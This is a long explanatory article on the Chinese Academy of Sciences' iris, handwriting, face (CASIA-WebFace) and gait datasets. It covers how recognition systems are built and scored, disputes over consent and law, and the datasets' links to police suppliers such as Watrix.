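# CASIA biometric datasets and the dispute over face and gait surveillance

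## CASIA and its iris and handwriting databases

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) is a state research institute in Beijing that works on artificial intelligence, computer vision and biometrics (the recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour). Since 2002 it has given researchers around the world databases of irises, faces, handwriting and walking people to train and test recognition systems. Researchers from the institute have founded companies that sell recognition products to Chinese police, which has led critics in the United States to call for export restrictions on CASIA. The databases are much more closely connected to the police products in some cases than in others, because images, methods, people and ownership can each pass from a laboratory to a police supplier without the others.

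China founded the institute now called CASIA in 1956. Stoff and Tiffert (2021) trace its later history in *Eyes Wide Open*, a critical report for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. In 1968 the government moved the institute into the space programme and gave it a second name, the 502 Institute of the People's Liberation Army. In 1970 it re-established the institute under its present name within the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By the end of 2020 CASIA had 1,062 full-time staff and 663 graduate students. Its biometrics groups belonged to the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition (NLPR), which dates from 1984, and many were part of the laboratory's Center for Research on Intelligent Perception and Computing (CRIPAC). CRIPAC calls itself China's largest research institute for biometric identification and says the needs it serves include national public security. It maintains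 gait, face, fingerprint, iris, palm print and handwriting databases. It also lists four start-up companies, including the gait recognition firm Watrix and the iris firms IrisKing and IriStar.

### How a recognition system compares people

Iris recognition software turns each photograph of an eye into a list of numbers and compares the lists. *Iris Recognition* (Sun, 2025), a lecture by one of the CASIA researchers behind the iris databases, describes the steps. A camera photographs the eye, usually in near-infrared light, which brings out texture even in dark irises. Software finds the inner edge of the iris, at the pupil, and the outer edge, at the white of the eye. It then stretches the ring between them into a standard shape, so that wide and narrow pupils give comparable results, and measures the texture at many points.

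In the classic method, which John Daugman introduced in 1993, those measurements become a string of zeros and ones, called an iris code. *The Best Bits in an Iris Code* (Hollingsworth, Bowyer and Flynn, 2009) describes how software compares two codes by computing the fraction of bits that differ, called the fractional Hamming distance. The codes 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two places out of eight, so their distance is 0.25. Codes from different eyes disagree on nearly half their bits, much as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from the same eye disagree on fewer, but they rarely match exactly. Using CASIA images of 1,000 people, *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) reports an average distance of 0.239 between pictures of the same eye and 0.454 between pictures of different eyes. With 0.35 as the cut-off for a match, the system wrongly accepted about 0.12% of the different-eye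 pairs and wrongly rejected about the same share of the same-eye pairs. Newer systems often use a neural network to produce the numbers, but they still compare a distance or similarity score with a cut-off.

The comparison can be used for verification or identification. Verification checks whether two samples come from the same person, as when a phone checks that the person unlocking it is its owner. Identification searches a gallery of stored samples from known people for the person who matches a new sample, called the probe. A database can serve as a training set, which supplies labelled examples for a model to learn from, or as a benchmark, a fixed collection with a fixed test procedure that lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. It can serve as both if researchers keep the training and test images apart.

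Two measures appear throughout the literature. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes whose closest match in the gallery is the right person, so a system that matches 190 of 200 probes correctly scores 95%. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches, so 10 acceptances in 10,000 comparisons give a rate of 0.1%. That rate may be good enough for unlocking a door, but in a search through a gallery of one million strangers it would produce about 1,000 wrong candidates for every probe.

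An iris matcher can score well on one measure of accuracy and poorly on another. *Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (2026) ran eight iris matchers on CASIA images. One of them, OSIRIS, ranked the right person first for 99.59% of probes in CASIA-Iris-Lamp, a measure called rank-1 accuracy. But it rejected 16.91% of genuine pairs when the threshold was set to hold the false match rate to 0.1%. Rank-1 accuracy also assumes that the person is in the gallery, since the matcher will still rank someone else first if they are not.

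False matches can occur even with good images. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025), which did not use CASIA data, counted 85 false acceptances by one matcher in 138,190 comparisons, a rate of 0.062%. Image quality did not predict these errors. The software scored some pairs of different irises as similar, so screening out poor images would not have helped.

### The iris databases

CASIA released the first version of its iris database in 2002. Zanlorensi, Laroca and colleagues (2019), in *Ocular Recognition Databases and Competitions*, describe it as one of the first in the literature, with 756 images of 108 eyes taken with a camera that CASIA built. The database spread widely, but Phillips, Bowyer and Flynn (2007), in *Comment on the CASIA v1 Iris Dataset*, pointed out that someone had edited the images, replacing each pupil with a circular region of uniform brightness. They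 found no mention of the editing in the literature, although CASIA's researchers had described in detail how they collected the data. The abstract of the printed version, *Comments on the CASIA version 1.0 iris data set* (2007), advises researchers to stop using the set unless they have a compelling reason that takes the editing into account.

The editing matters because finding the pupil is part of the test. *Deep Neural Networks for Accurate Iris Recognition* describes a standard method that searches for the circular path along which brightness changes most. A natural pupil is rarely a perfect circle and often contains bright reflections of the camera's lamps. The uniform disc in the edited images removes both difficulties, so a method can do almost perfectly on version 1 and badly on untouched photographs. Every later step depends on the pupil's boundary, so the editing also raises whole-system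 scores, by an amount that can't be determined from the published figures. Comparisons of iris texture on version 1 still have some value because the reported editing concerns the pupil, but they benefit from artificially easy pupil detection.

Version 1 remained in use after the warning. *An Iris Recognition System Using A New Method of Iris Localization*, written after CASIA had released version 4, tests on version 1 and two other sets and reports pupil detection rates of 99.9% to 100%. CASIA's *Databases for Download* page now offers version 4 and several newer sets, but not version 1.

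Version 2, from 2004, has 2,400 images from two cameras, one made by the Japanese manufacturer OKI and the other by CASIA. Version 3 has 22,034 images of more than 700 people. Zanlorensi and colleagues date it to 2010, which must be too late, because other researchers published results on it in 2009. Version 4 keeps the three parts of version 3 and adds three more, bringing the total to 54,601 images. CASIA puts the number of real people at more than 1,800, with some overlap between the parts. The image and subject counts below come from CASIA, Zanlorensi and colleagues, and, for the long-range part, *Deep Learning for Iris Recognition* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2023).

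| Part of version 4 | Images | People | Camera | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2,639 | 249 | CASIA close-up camera | Fine texture |
| Lamp | 16,212 | 411 | OKI hand-held camera | Pupils widening and narrowing as a lamp goes on and off |
| Twins | 3,183 | 200 | OKI hand-held camera | Likeness between twins, photographed at a Beijing twins festival |
| Distance | 2,567 | 142 | CASIA long-range system | Capture from three metres |
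| Thousand | 20,000 | 1,000 | IrisKing IKEMB-100 | Larger galleries, glasses and reflections |
| Syn | 10,000 | 1,000 artificial identities | None | Synthetic irises generated from version 1 textures |

The new parts reflect what CASIA wanted researchers to work on next. It named two obstacles to wider use of iris recognition: people had to stand close to the camera, and researchers had tested their methods on only a few hundred people at a time. The Distance part addresses the first obstacle, and the Thousand part addresses the second. The first matters more for surveillance. The long-range system searches its field of view for an iris, face or palm print, and its images include much of the face as well as both eyes. The close-up images in Interval suit settings where the person knows about the camera and holds still for it.

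CASIA has continued to work on recognising less cooperative subjects, though its own evidence shows that they remain hard to recognise. Sun describes a later prototype that works at up to ten metres on three or more people at once, including people walking at one metre per second. Two newer datasets come from CASIA's prototypes. One, CASIA-Iris-Degradation, contains 36,539 images of 255 people, and CASIA found that even the best neural networks it tried were not robust to half-open eyes, off-angle views and dilated pupils.

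The iris companies supplied equipment for some of the datasets. An IrisKing camera took the pictures for the Thousand part. A newer IrisKing model took those for CASIA-Iris-Africa, a set of more than 1,000 people in Nigeria, and an IriStar device collected another recent set. This shows a working relationship between the institute and the firms, but does not establish that either firm trained a product on the images.

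### Access and use

Anyone can now download version 4 from CASIA's page. The terms allow research and educational use, forbid redistribution, and disclaim liability for "undesirable consequences". CASIA also asks users to credit it and send it copies of their papers. The same restrictions apply to the African set. CASIA reserves all rights, and the terms do not limit what it, or a company it licensed, could do with the images. The page describes the cameras and lighting at length but does not mention what the participants consented to.

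When CASIA released version 4 of its iris database, it counted more than 3,000 users of the earlier versions in 70 countries or regions. By January 2025, Sun put the figure at more than 30,000 researchers in 170 countries or regions. Those are the institute's own counts, but independent evidence also suggests heavy use. Yin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on deep learning for iris recognition and found four CASIA datasets among the most popular.

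Much of the work has little to do with policing. *SIP-SegNet* (2020) used 52,034 version 4 images for a network that outlines the parts of the eye. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* used CASIA data to study how to protect iris records. *Interpretable Deep Learning-Based Forensic Iris Segmentation and Recognition* (2021) is closer to police work. It describes a tool to help forensic examiners, whose training data included CASIA images and photographs of dead people's eyes.

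Version 4 is becoming too easy a benchmark for the best systems. In *Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation*, the matcher VeriEye reached 100% rank-1 accuracy on both Lamp and Thousand, while the weakest of the eight matchers scored 84.74% on Lamp and 43.63% on Thousand. Good scores on these sets also may not carry over to other populations. Sun reports a test in which the system, at a false match rate of 0.1%, rejected 3.53% of genuine pairs in Lamp and 1.17% in Distance, but 49.48% in the African set. Such a system would need a much looser cut-off to be usable in Nigeria, which would produce more false matches.

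Being in version 4 does not put its 1,800 research participants on a watch list, because a police system needs a gallery of the people the police want to find. But a supplier could use the database to develop or tune a better method. Sun lists public security and border control among the applications of iris recognition, along with mobile payment and attendance checks in coal mines. Sun also says that CASIA's technology has helped more than 3 million refugees in the Middle East receive United Nations aid. The same method can plausibly serve all of these uses, so a list of applications does not show where the data went.

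### Reading handwriting and identifying the writer

CASIA's best-known handwriting databases are used to train software to recognize handwriting. CASIA-HWDB holds scanned images of Chinese handwriting, and CASIA-OLHWDB holds the movements of the pen. *CASIA online and offline Chinese handwriting databases*, by Liu, Yin and colleagues, reports that 1,020 people wrote on paper with a digital pen, so the same writing produced both kinds of record. The sets of isolated characters contain about 3.9 million samples in 7,356 classes, nearly all of them Chinese characters and the rest symbols. Other sets contain continuous text. The citation index Scopus lists 507 citations of the paper and 295 of a companion study, *Online and offline handwritten Chinese character recognition*, in which Liu, Yin and colleagues gave baseline results for other researchers to improve on.

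CASIA researchers also used the data to run public competitions in 2011 and 2013. In 2013, the best entries correctly recognized 94.77% of isolated characters from scanned images and 97.39% from pen movements. By 2017, neural networks had passed 97% on the scanned images too.

The conditions of use for the handwriting data resemble those for the iris data, and they are not easy to enforce. UndefinedCpp's *CASIA Character Sample Dataset* reposts character samples on the public platform Hugging Face, along with CASIA's rule that only the named applicant's research group may use them.

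A separate, much smaller database is for identifying who wrote a text. CASIA's *Handwriting Databases* (2016) page describes 1,074 texts by 188 people, who wrote in Chinese and English on a graphics tablet in 2007. The tablet recorded the time and the pen's position, angle and pressure at every point along a stroke. CASIA named each file after its writer and offers the data free to researchers studying writer identification.

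The two collections look alike, but their labels train models for different tasks. In the reading databases the label is the character, so a model learns to ignore differences between people's handwriting. A model trained on the writer database, where the label is the person, learns to recognize those differences regardless of the words written. Only the second task produces a biometric. A state can still use character recognition to search handwritten letters or forms, but it has to identify the writer by other means.

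Even the database built for identifying writers is of limited use in police work, because an anonymous note on paper does not record pen angle or timing. A database built for recognizing characters can also be put to other uses later. If it keeps each writer's samples together, a researcher can replace the character labels with writer labels and train a model to tell the 1,020 people apart.

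## CASIA-WebFace: face images collected from the web

CASIA researchers built CASIA-WebFace, a face database from 2014, by downloading photographs of celebrities from IMDb, a website about films and television. The celebrities were not involved, whereas people took part in CASIA's iris and handwriting collections in person.

Yi, Lei and colleagues built CASIA-WebFace to address a shortage of public training data. In *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), they wrote that the best face recognition systems came from groups with private photo collections. Facebook had 4.4 million images of 4,030 people, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong had about 200,000 images of 10,177 people. Anyone could download good software for training neural networks, but not the face images to train them on, so most researchers couldn't work on large-scale face recognition. Comparing the groups that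 could was also difficult, because a higher score might come from a better method or from more photographs.

### How CASIA built the dataset

Downloading faces is easy, but working out whose faces they are is hard. IMDb helped because each celebrity's page has a main photo, usually of that person alone, and a gallery of other photos with name tags. Yi and colleagues used this structure as follows:

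1. They searched for celebrities born between 1940 and 2014 and kept those with a main photo. This gave 38,423 people and 903,304 images.
2. They ran face detection software, which found 1,556,352 faces in 844,126 of the images. Some of these were duplicates, since one photo can appear in several galleries.
3. They grouped the faces by person. Their own earlier recognition engine turned each face into a numerical template. The main photo served as a starting example for each celebrity, and photos with only one face supplied more examples. In group photos, the software matched faces only to the people in the name tags, so it had a few candidates to consider instead of 38,423.
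4. They looked through the resulting folders by hand and deleted faces that were in the wrong one.
5. They dropped everyone with fewer than 15 images. They also removed 1,043 people whose names matched those in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public test set of 13,233 web photos of 5,749 people.

The overlap with LFW mattered because a network can score well on people in its training data without being good at recognising anyone else. After these steps, 494,414 images of 10,575 people remained, about 47 per person.

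### The 2014 network and its scores

Yi and colleagues then trained an 11-layer neural network on the images to pick the right name out of 10,575 and to give similar outputs for two photos of the same person. After training, they discarded the naming layer and kept the 320 numbers the network computed for each face. A system can compare those numbers to recognise people who were never in the training set.

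In the standard LFW test, a system decides whether each of 6,000 pairs of photos shows one person or two. CASIA's network got 96.13% right with a simple comparison and 97.73% after the researchers tuned the comparison on LFW's training images. Facebook's DeepFace had reached 97.35% with seven networks, and DeepID2 had reached 98.97% with 25. On YouTube Faces, a test made from video clips, CASIA's network scored 92.24% and DeepFace 91.4%.

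Those results were strong for 2014 but are ordinary now. *SteerFace* (Mi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer network on CASIA-WebFace and reached 99.38% accuracy on LFW, reducing the error rate from 2.27% to 0.62% with essentially the same photographs.

The 2014 network did much worse on watch-list search, a task closer to surveillance, in which the system has to find people who are in the gallery without raising alarms for strangers. With the threshold set so that 1% of strangers would cause a false alarm, the network correctly identified only 28.90% of the people it should have found. Yi and colleagues, who clearly had surveillance in mind, concluded that face recognition still fell well short of what it required.

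### How many labels are wrong

Yi and colleagues couldn't guarantee that every face was labeled with the right name, and they suggested that a few errors might even make a network more robust. Later tests didn't support that suggestion. *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017) compared networks trained on CASIA-WebFace with 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the labels deliberately changed, and found that the network with no added errors performed best.

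Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, estimated how many of CASIA-WebFace's labels were wrong. Most of the team worked at SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company. They randomly sampled 30 people from the dataset and sorted their labels by hand into correct, doubtful and wrong. Counting the doubtful labels as correct gave a lower bound, and counting them as wrong gave an upper bound. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-Tolerant Paradigm for Training Face Recognition CNNs*, reported the resulting estimate as 9.3% to 13%, which would be roughly 46,000 to 64,000 images. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 30 people are less than 0.3% of those in the dataset and may not be typical.

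Still, the estimate roughly fits the results of cleaning the data. A list shared in *Using washed up CASIA-webface dataset*, a 2016 discussion among users of the OpenFace software, removed 27,703 images, or 5.6%. Hu and colleagues used a hand-cleaned version with about 455,000 images, 8% fewer than the original. Another list, in *Face Recognition via Active Annotation and Learning* by Ye, Shao and colleagues, has 445,327 images, about 10% fewer.

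CASIA-WebFace is fairly clean for a set of faces collected from the web. Hu and colleagues give an error rate of about 50% for the original MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft dataset of about 10 million images. Wang and colleagues compared the two as training sets in a test that searched a gallery of more than a million images. The network trained on CASIA-WebFace ranked the right person first for 70.89% of probes, and the one trained on MS-Celeb-1M did so for 73.99%, although MS-Celeb-1M had more than 17 times as many images. CASIA-WebFace may be clean partly because it lacks difficult faces. Wang and colleagues suspected that CASIA's grouping method had missed many of them, since it could keep only those that the older recognition engine matched.

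### Larger datasets and synthetic faces

CASIA-WebFace is now small. The figures for the later datasets below come from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *WebFace260M*.

| Dataset | Images | People | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 494,414 | 10,575 | Software grouping, then a manual check |
| VGGFace2 | 3.3 million | 9,000 | Partly automatic cleaning |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 10 million | 100,000 | Uncleaned |
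| WebFace42M | 42 million | 2 million | Automatic cleaning |
| WebFace260M | 260 million | 4 million | Uncleaned |

Researchers at Tsinghua University, Imperial College London and the company XForwardAI built WebFace260M, which isn't a CASIA product despite the similar name. WebFace42M is its cleaned version. In May 2026, *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* still described the WebFace260M family as the largest public benchmark of its kind that its authors knew of.

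Researchers now also use CASIA-WebFace as the benchmark for synthetic face data, computer-generated pictures of people who don't exist. They train one network on CASIA-WebFace and another on a synthetic set of about the same size, then test both on real faces. Mi and colleagues report an average accuracy over five tests of 94.78% with the real photographs and 93.72% with their own synthetic set. With 1.2 million synthetic images, the average rose to 94.37%. SynFace, a method from 2021, reached only 74.75%, so the gap has shrunk in five years from 20 percentage points to about one.

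In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues, 2025), training on the synthetic set Arc2Face scored higher than training on CASIA-WebFace, at 95.99% against 94.74%. Arc2Face's generator learned from millions of real images in WebFace42M. Mi and colleagues list only 93.15% for a 1.2-million-image version of Arc2Face, so the ranking seems to depend heavily on the version and the training set-up.

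Synthetic data hasn't removed the need for real faces, either. Mi and colleagues trained their generator on CASIA-WebFace, which has hundreds of thousands of photographs. When they used a smaller collection of 52,000 real photographs instead, average accuracy fell from 93.21% to 84.54% under the same settings. Even if the recognition network is trained only on synthetic images, much of its accuracy depends on the real photographs used to train the generator.

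### Did the people in the pictures agree?

Critics object to how researchers collected these real faces. Harvey, in *Origins and Endpoints*, argues that many face recognition datasets rely on "data collected without consent or oversight". CASIA-WebFace fits that description. Yi and colleagues do not describe asking the people pictured for permission. Their search covered birth years up to 2014, so it could include child actors. The recognition engine also made a template of every face the software detected, including those of bystanders with no name tag.

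Defenders of such datasets point out that the images were already public. Zhu and colleagues make this argument for WebFace260M and add that they give access only to qualified research groups that sign a licence. The other main defence is reproducibility, which was the original reason for CASIA-WebFace. If everyone can train on the same images, anyone can check whether a new method is really better.

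The argument that the images were already public seems weak. An actor who poses for a publicity photo expects strangers to look at it, but that doesn't mean the actor agreed to help train face recognition. Reproducibility is a better argument, but it only shows that researchers need some shared dataset. Photographs of paid volunteers could serve the same purpose, though half a million such photographs would cost far more to collect.

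Mi and colleagues note that most face datasets came from the web without informed consent, yet they give CASIA-WebFace as an example of "legally compliant real data". That description is hard to reconcile with how CASIA collected the images, which also came from the web.

### Withdrawn datasets and surviving copies

Microsoft faced the same objection over MS-Celeb-1M, which it published in 2016. The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* reports that nobody had asked the people pictured for consent, and that the dataset's users included military researchers and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii. Microsoft removed the dataset days after the Financial Times reported on its use by companies. It said the site had been for academic purposes. Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, dates the removal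 to some time after April 2019.

People kept using the images after MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn. A year later, *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found the dataset still available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service. In *Different Defects, Different Effects* (October 2026), Dias, Pinto and colleagues trained networks on MS1MV3, a cleaned descendant with 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) opposes retracting LAION-400M, another large collection, and recommends a stricter licence instead. But MS-Celeb-1M was also meant for academic use, and companies used it anyway.

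There is no clear sign that CASIA-WebFace has been withdrawn. Vidal and colleagues name MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2 as examples of retracted datasets, but not CASIA-WebFace. The official way to get the dataset was to apply to CASIA. According to a blogger's copy of the download page, *CASIA WebFace Database*, applicants had to send a signed agreement from a university, and CASIA didn't accept personal requests. It is unclear whether the institute still answers applications.

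Researchers may be able to get the dataset without asking CASIA. In 2016, the OpenFace users were sharing a cleaned copy through the Chinese file host Baidu. Its folders had numbers instead of names, which makes it harder for people to find out whether they are in it. Mi and colleagues give the dataset's size as 490,000 images, slightly below the original count, which suggests that they used a processed copy. If CASIA withdrew the dataset, these copies would probably stay in use, as copies of MS-Celeb-1M have.

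### What two recent laws cover

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. CASIA used AI to sort faces from the internet, but it gathered them in Beijing a decade before the ban. It also worked from a list of named celebrities, so it is doubtful that the scraping was "untargeted".

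The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans exclude face databases used only to train or test models, provided that nobody identifies the people in them. The ban targets services that let customers identify a stranger from an uploaded photo. CASIA-WebFace is a training set, although its subjects are famous enough to identify. A European laboratory that downloads it today probably faces more legal risk from the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, which treats biometric data as sensitive and has its own rules for research.

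China's rules contain a more explicit exemption. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued measures on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025. They require organisations that use the technology to have a specific and necessary purpose, assess the risks and, in many cases, obtain consent. But Article 2 exempts processing faces in China for research and development or algorithm training, so the measures would not cover building a new CASIA-WebFace in Beijing.

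China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 would still apply. It classes biometric data as sensitive and normally requires separate consent to use it, but allows reasonable use of information that is already public unless the person objects. It is debatable whether training a face recognition model on an actor's publicity photos counts as reasonable use. The EU ban and the Chinese measures mainly regulate recognising people, and training sets are left largely to general privacy law.

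### Links to police products

There is no documented case of a police product trained on CASIA-WebFace. However, AuthenMetric, a face recognition firm, helped fund the 2014 paper, and the blogger's copy of the download page gives an AuthenMetric email address for requests. The firm was evidently close to the project, but this doesn't establish what data it used to train its products.

The second link is SenseTime, which BusinessDay describes as a supplier of equipment to officials in Xinjiang, the region where China has tracked and interned Uyghurs. SenseTime's researchers certainly had the CASIA-WebFace images, because Wang and colleagues trained networks on them for their 2018 study. But the study's results give a reason to doubt that the company would have relied on those images in a product. A network trained on the team's own, larger IMDb collection ranked the right person first for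 84.06% of probes, compared with 70.89% for one trained on CASIA-WebFace.

The mix of faces in CASIA-WebFace also makes it a poor choice for policing in China. Vidal and colleagues give its composition as 84.5% Caucasian and 2.6% Asian. Zhu and colleagues used four million images from their own dataset to test how much such imbalances matter. At a very strict threshold, the system wrongly rejected 13.7% of East Asian pairs that showed the same person, compared with 9.4% of Caucasian pairs. Training on a more balanced selection cut the gap from 4.3 percentage points to 2.8.

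The method is more likely to have been useful to police suppliers than the images are. Yi and colleagues published every step of the method and wrote that by following them "anyone can easily train a high performance face recognition engine". A company with its own photographs of Chinese faces could have trained one without using any images from CASIA-WebFace.

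## From the CASIA gait databases to Watrix and police use

CASIA's gait data has a much closer link to a police supplier than its face data does. Gait recognition identifies people by their body shape and walk. It can work when a face is hidden or too small to make out, and the person doesn't have to cooperate or look towards the camera. Watrix, a Beijing company that has developed gait recognition for Chinese police, helped CASIA build its newest gait database.

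### The gait databases

In 2001, CASIA began filming people as they walked. According to *Trait of Gait* (2019), dataset A contains 240 short videos of 20 people, who each walked four times in front of a building while cameras recorded them from three directions. *Gait Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (2022) describes two larger sets from 2005, B and C, and a fourth set, D, which combines pictures of people walking with measurements of the pressure under their feet.

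| Database | People | How CASIA filmed them | What varies | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2001) | 20 | Outdoors, from 3 directions | Direction | CASIA |
| B (2005) | 124 | From 11 angles at once | Angle, bags, coats | CASIA |
| C (2005) | 153 | With thermal infrared cameras | Walking speed, backpacks | CASIA |
| E (in use by 2020) | More than 1,000 | Outdoors, from 26 or 28 angles | Angle, bags, clothing, walking style, background | CASIA and Watrix |

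Dataset E is by far the largest. In *CASIA-E*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe nearly a million videos collected over five months in three kinds of outdoor scene. They recorded each person's age, gender, height, weight and nationality. They thought few organisations used gait recognition partly because researchers lacked a big enough set of realistic outdoor videos, and they hoped CASIA-E would help industry as well as universities.

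*HID 2022* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a report on an international gait recognition contest, says that CASIA and Watrix created the CASIA-E dataset. The Huang in both author lists is Huang Yongzhen, who founded Watrix. Outside researchers have to apply for CASIA's gait data and wait for approval, but Watrix presumably had the CASIA-E videos from the start. That doesn't establish that Watrix trained its police product on them. The product came out in October 2018, and the contest first used CASIA-E in 2020.

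### How software compares two walks

Many gait recognition methods start from silhouettes. Software finds the walker in each frame of a video and keeps only the filled-in outline, which discards the face and the colour of the clothes. Chao, He and colleagues (2018), in *GaitSet*, introduced a method of this kind that researchers still use as a point of comparison. It treats a walk as an unordered set of silhouettes, X, and computes a description of the walker, f, in three stages:

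f = H(G(F(X)))

F is a neural network that measures features of each silhouette separately. G merges the measurements from all the frames, for example by keeping the highest value of each feature, so scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 from three frames become 0.9, whatever order the frames came in. H divides the result into horizontal strips, from the whole body down to narrow bands, and turns each strip into a list of numbers. The software compares two walks by the distance between their lists.

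The network learns from groups of labelled walks. If it places two walks by the same person 0.8 apart and another person's walk only 0.7 from one of them, training adjusts the network to reduce the first distance and increase the second.

GaitSet ignores the order of the frames. Chao and colleagues argue that the order is redundant because the shape of each silhouette already shows which point in the stride it comes from. GaitSet identified 82.5% of walks correctly from only seven frames. It evidently relies heavily on body shape, which helps explain why a coat reduces its accuracy so much.

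### The standard test on CASIA-B

CASIA-B is the usual benchmark for such methods. Each of its 124 people walked ten times: six times normally, twice with a bag and twice in a coat or jacket. Eleven cameras filmed every walk from angles between 0 and 180 degrees, spaced 18 degrees apart, giving 110 videos of each person.

CASIA didn't set an official split between training and test data. Researchers most often train on the first 74 people and test on the other 50. The first four normal walks of each test person form the gallery. The probes are the person's other two normal walks, two walks with a bag and two in a coat, and researchers report a separate score for each condition.

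Suppose the probe shows person 80 in a coat, filmed from the side. The software measures how much this walk differs from each of 200 gallery walks, four for each of the 50 people, filmed at another angle, say from the front. If the most similar one belongs to person 80, the answer is correct. The researchers repeat this for the other combinations of angles, excluding those where probe and gallery share an angle, and average the results. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

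GaitSet scored 95.0% on normal walks, 87.2% with bags and 70.4% with coats. Training on fewer people lowered the scores considerably, especially for coats. The score for coats was 62.5% when Chao and colleagues trained on 62 people and 40.9% when they trained on 24. A company that can film more people therefore has an advantage, even if it uses a published method.

### Scores in everyday settings

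*Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method called Origins on CASIA-B and on more realistic datasets. Co-author Huang Yongzhen lists both Beijing Normal University and Watrix as affiliations. The table shows rank-1 accuracy.

| Test | People in the test | GaitSet (2018) | Origins (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B, normal walking | 50 | 95.0% | 99.3% |
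| CASIA-B, with a bag | 50 | 87.2% | 97.4% |
| CASIA-B, in a coat | 50 | 70.4% | 90.3% |
| SUSTech1K, all conditions | 850 | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| SUSTech1K, changed clothing | 850 | 37.4% | 64.8% |
| SUSTech1K, at night | 850 | 23.0% | 29.6% |
| Gait3D | 1,000 | 36.7% | 75.8% |
| GREW | 6,000 | 46.3% | 80.8% |
| CCGR-MINI | 399 | 13.8% | 41.5% |

Normal walking on CASIA-B is close to solved. Progress on recognizing people in coats has slowed, since a 2024 method had already reached 90.0%. The other datasets are harder, partly because they have more people to choose from and were filmed under less controlled conditions. GREW uses footage from 882 cameras. Gait3D was filmed in a supermarket, where, according to *Beyond Motion Pattern* (2025), 39 cameras recorded 4,000 people. CCGR-MINI has fewer test people than either, but it mixes 53 conditions, and even the 2026 method misidentifies most of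 the probes.

Silhouettes alone may be poorly suited to gait recognition at night. *MHRGait* (2026) adds body-pose information to DeepGaitV2, an older silhouette method, and reports a gain of 28.4 percentage points on the SUSTech1K night test. Huang and colleagues list DeepGaitV2 at 28.8% on that test, so the combined method should reach about 57%. That would be nearly double Origins' score, but the error rate would still be above 40%.

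These scores also depend on training and testing with similar videos. *MHRGait* reports that Gait-X, a 2025 method, identified 81.8% of normal walks but only 28.5% of walks in coats when it was trained on a different dataset and tested on a version of CASIA-B. The much older GaitSet scored 73.4% for coats on the same version. A police force faces the same problem when it buys a system trained elsewhere and connects it to its own cameras.

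The contest that had used CASIA-E switched to another dataset in 2023 and stopped supplying training data to test this. In *Human Identification at a Distance*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the best team in 2025, from Fujitsu, identified people with 94.2% accuracy in a test of 859. The team trained on five public datasets, including CASIA-B, and on private videos of another 1,006 people.

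That result is impressive, but the contest was easier than identifying people on a street. Everyone in the probes was also in the gallery, while police can't assume that a passer-by is on their list. Each person also appeared exactly once, and the fourth-placed team used an algorithm that limited how many probes it could assign to the same person.

### Who founded and owns Watrix

Huang Yongzhen earned a degree at NLPR, where he studied under Tan Tieniu, the senior CASIA researcher who directs CRIPAC. He then worked at CRIPAC as an associate researcher and founded Watrix in 2016. According to Stoff and Tiffert's 2021 report, which took its figures from an online business information service, Huang owned 20.6% of the company, the computer maker Lenovo 16.5%, Tan 6.6% and CASIA, through its investment arm, 3.8%. CASIA's stake was far too small to control Watrix, but it gave the institute a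 financial interest in the company's success. The laboratory and the firm were thus linked through both people and ownership. The evidence that Watrix also used the laboratory's methods is weaker, though Huang had spent years on gait research at CASIA and probably drew on some of it.

In October 2018 Watrix launched a product for public security departments. The company said the product could pick out a suspect up to 50 metres away, from any angle, by day or night, whatever the person was wearing. Published research gives good reason to doubt the claims about night and clothing. Eight years later, a paper with Watrix's founder among its authors reports 64.8% accuracy after a change of clothing and 29.6% at night. Infrared cameras might improve the night figure, but Watrix's selling point was that its software worked with ordinary surveillance footage.

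### What police did with it

*Chinese ‘gait recognition’ tech IDs people by how they walk*, an Associated Press article from November 2018, reported that Watrix's software couldn't identify people in real time. Users had to upload a video first, so it was a tool for detectives searching recordings after a crime. The program took about ten minutes to search an hour of footage, so one copy would need about a week to search an hour of video from each of 1,000 cameras.

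The Associated Press reported that police were already using gait recognition on the streets of Beijing and Shanghai, and that security officials in Xinjiang had expressed interest. It didn't name a police source for the first claim or report a purchase in Xinjiang. The columnist Shi Shusi told the agency that using biometrics to maintain social stability was "an unstoppable trend" and "great business". Mark Nixon, a gait recognition researcher at the University of Southampton, pointed out that people know their faces can identify them but don't realise that their walk can too. He thought the technology could make life safer and more convenient, and he and Huang later helped write the report on the 2022 contest.

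Awareness matters because people can't easily disguise how they walk. Huang told the Associated Press that limping or hunching over wouldn't fool the software, because it analyses the whole body. He later conceded that covering the legs would lower the recognition score.

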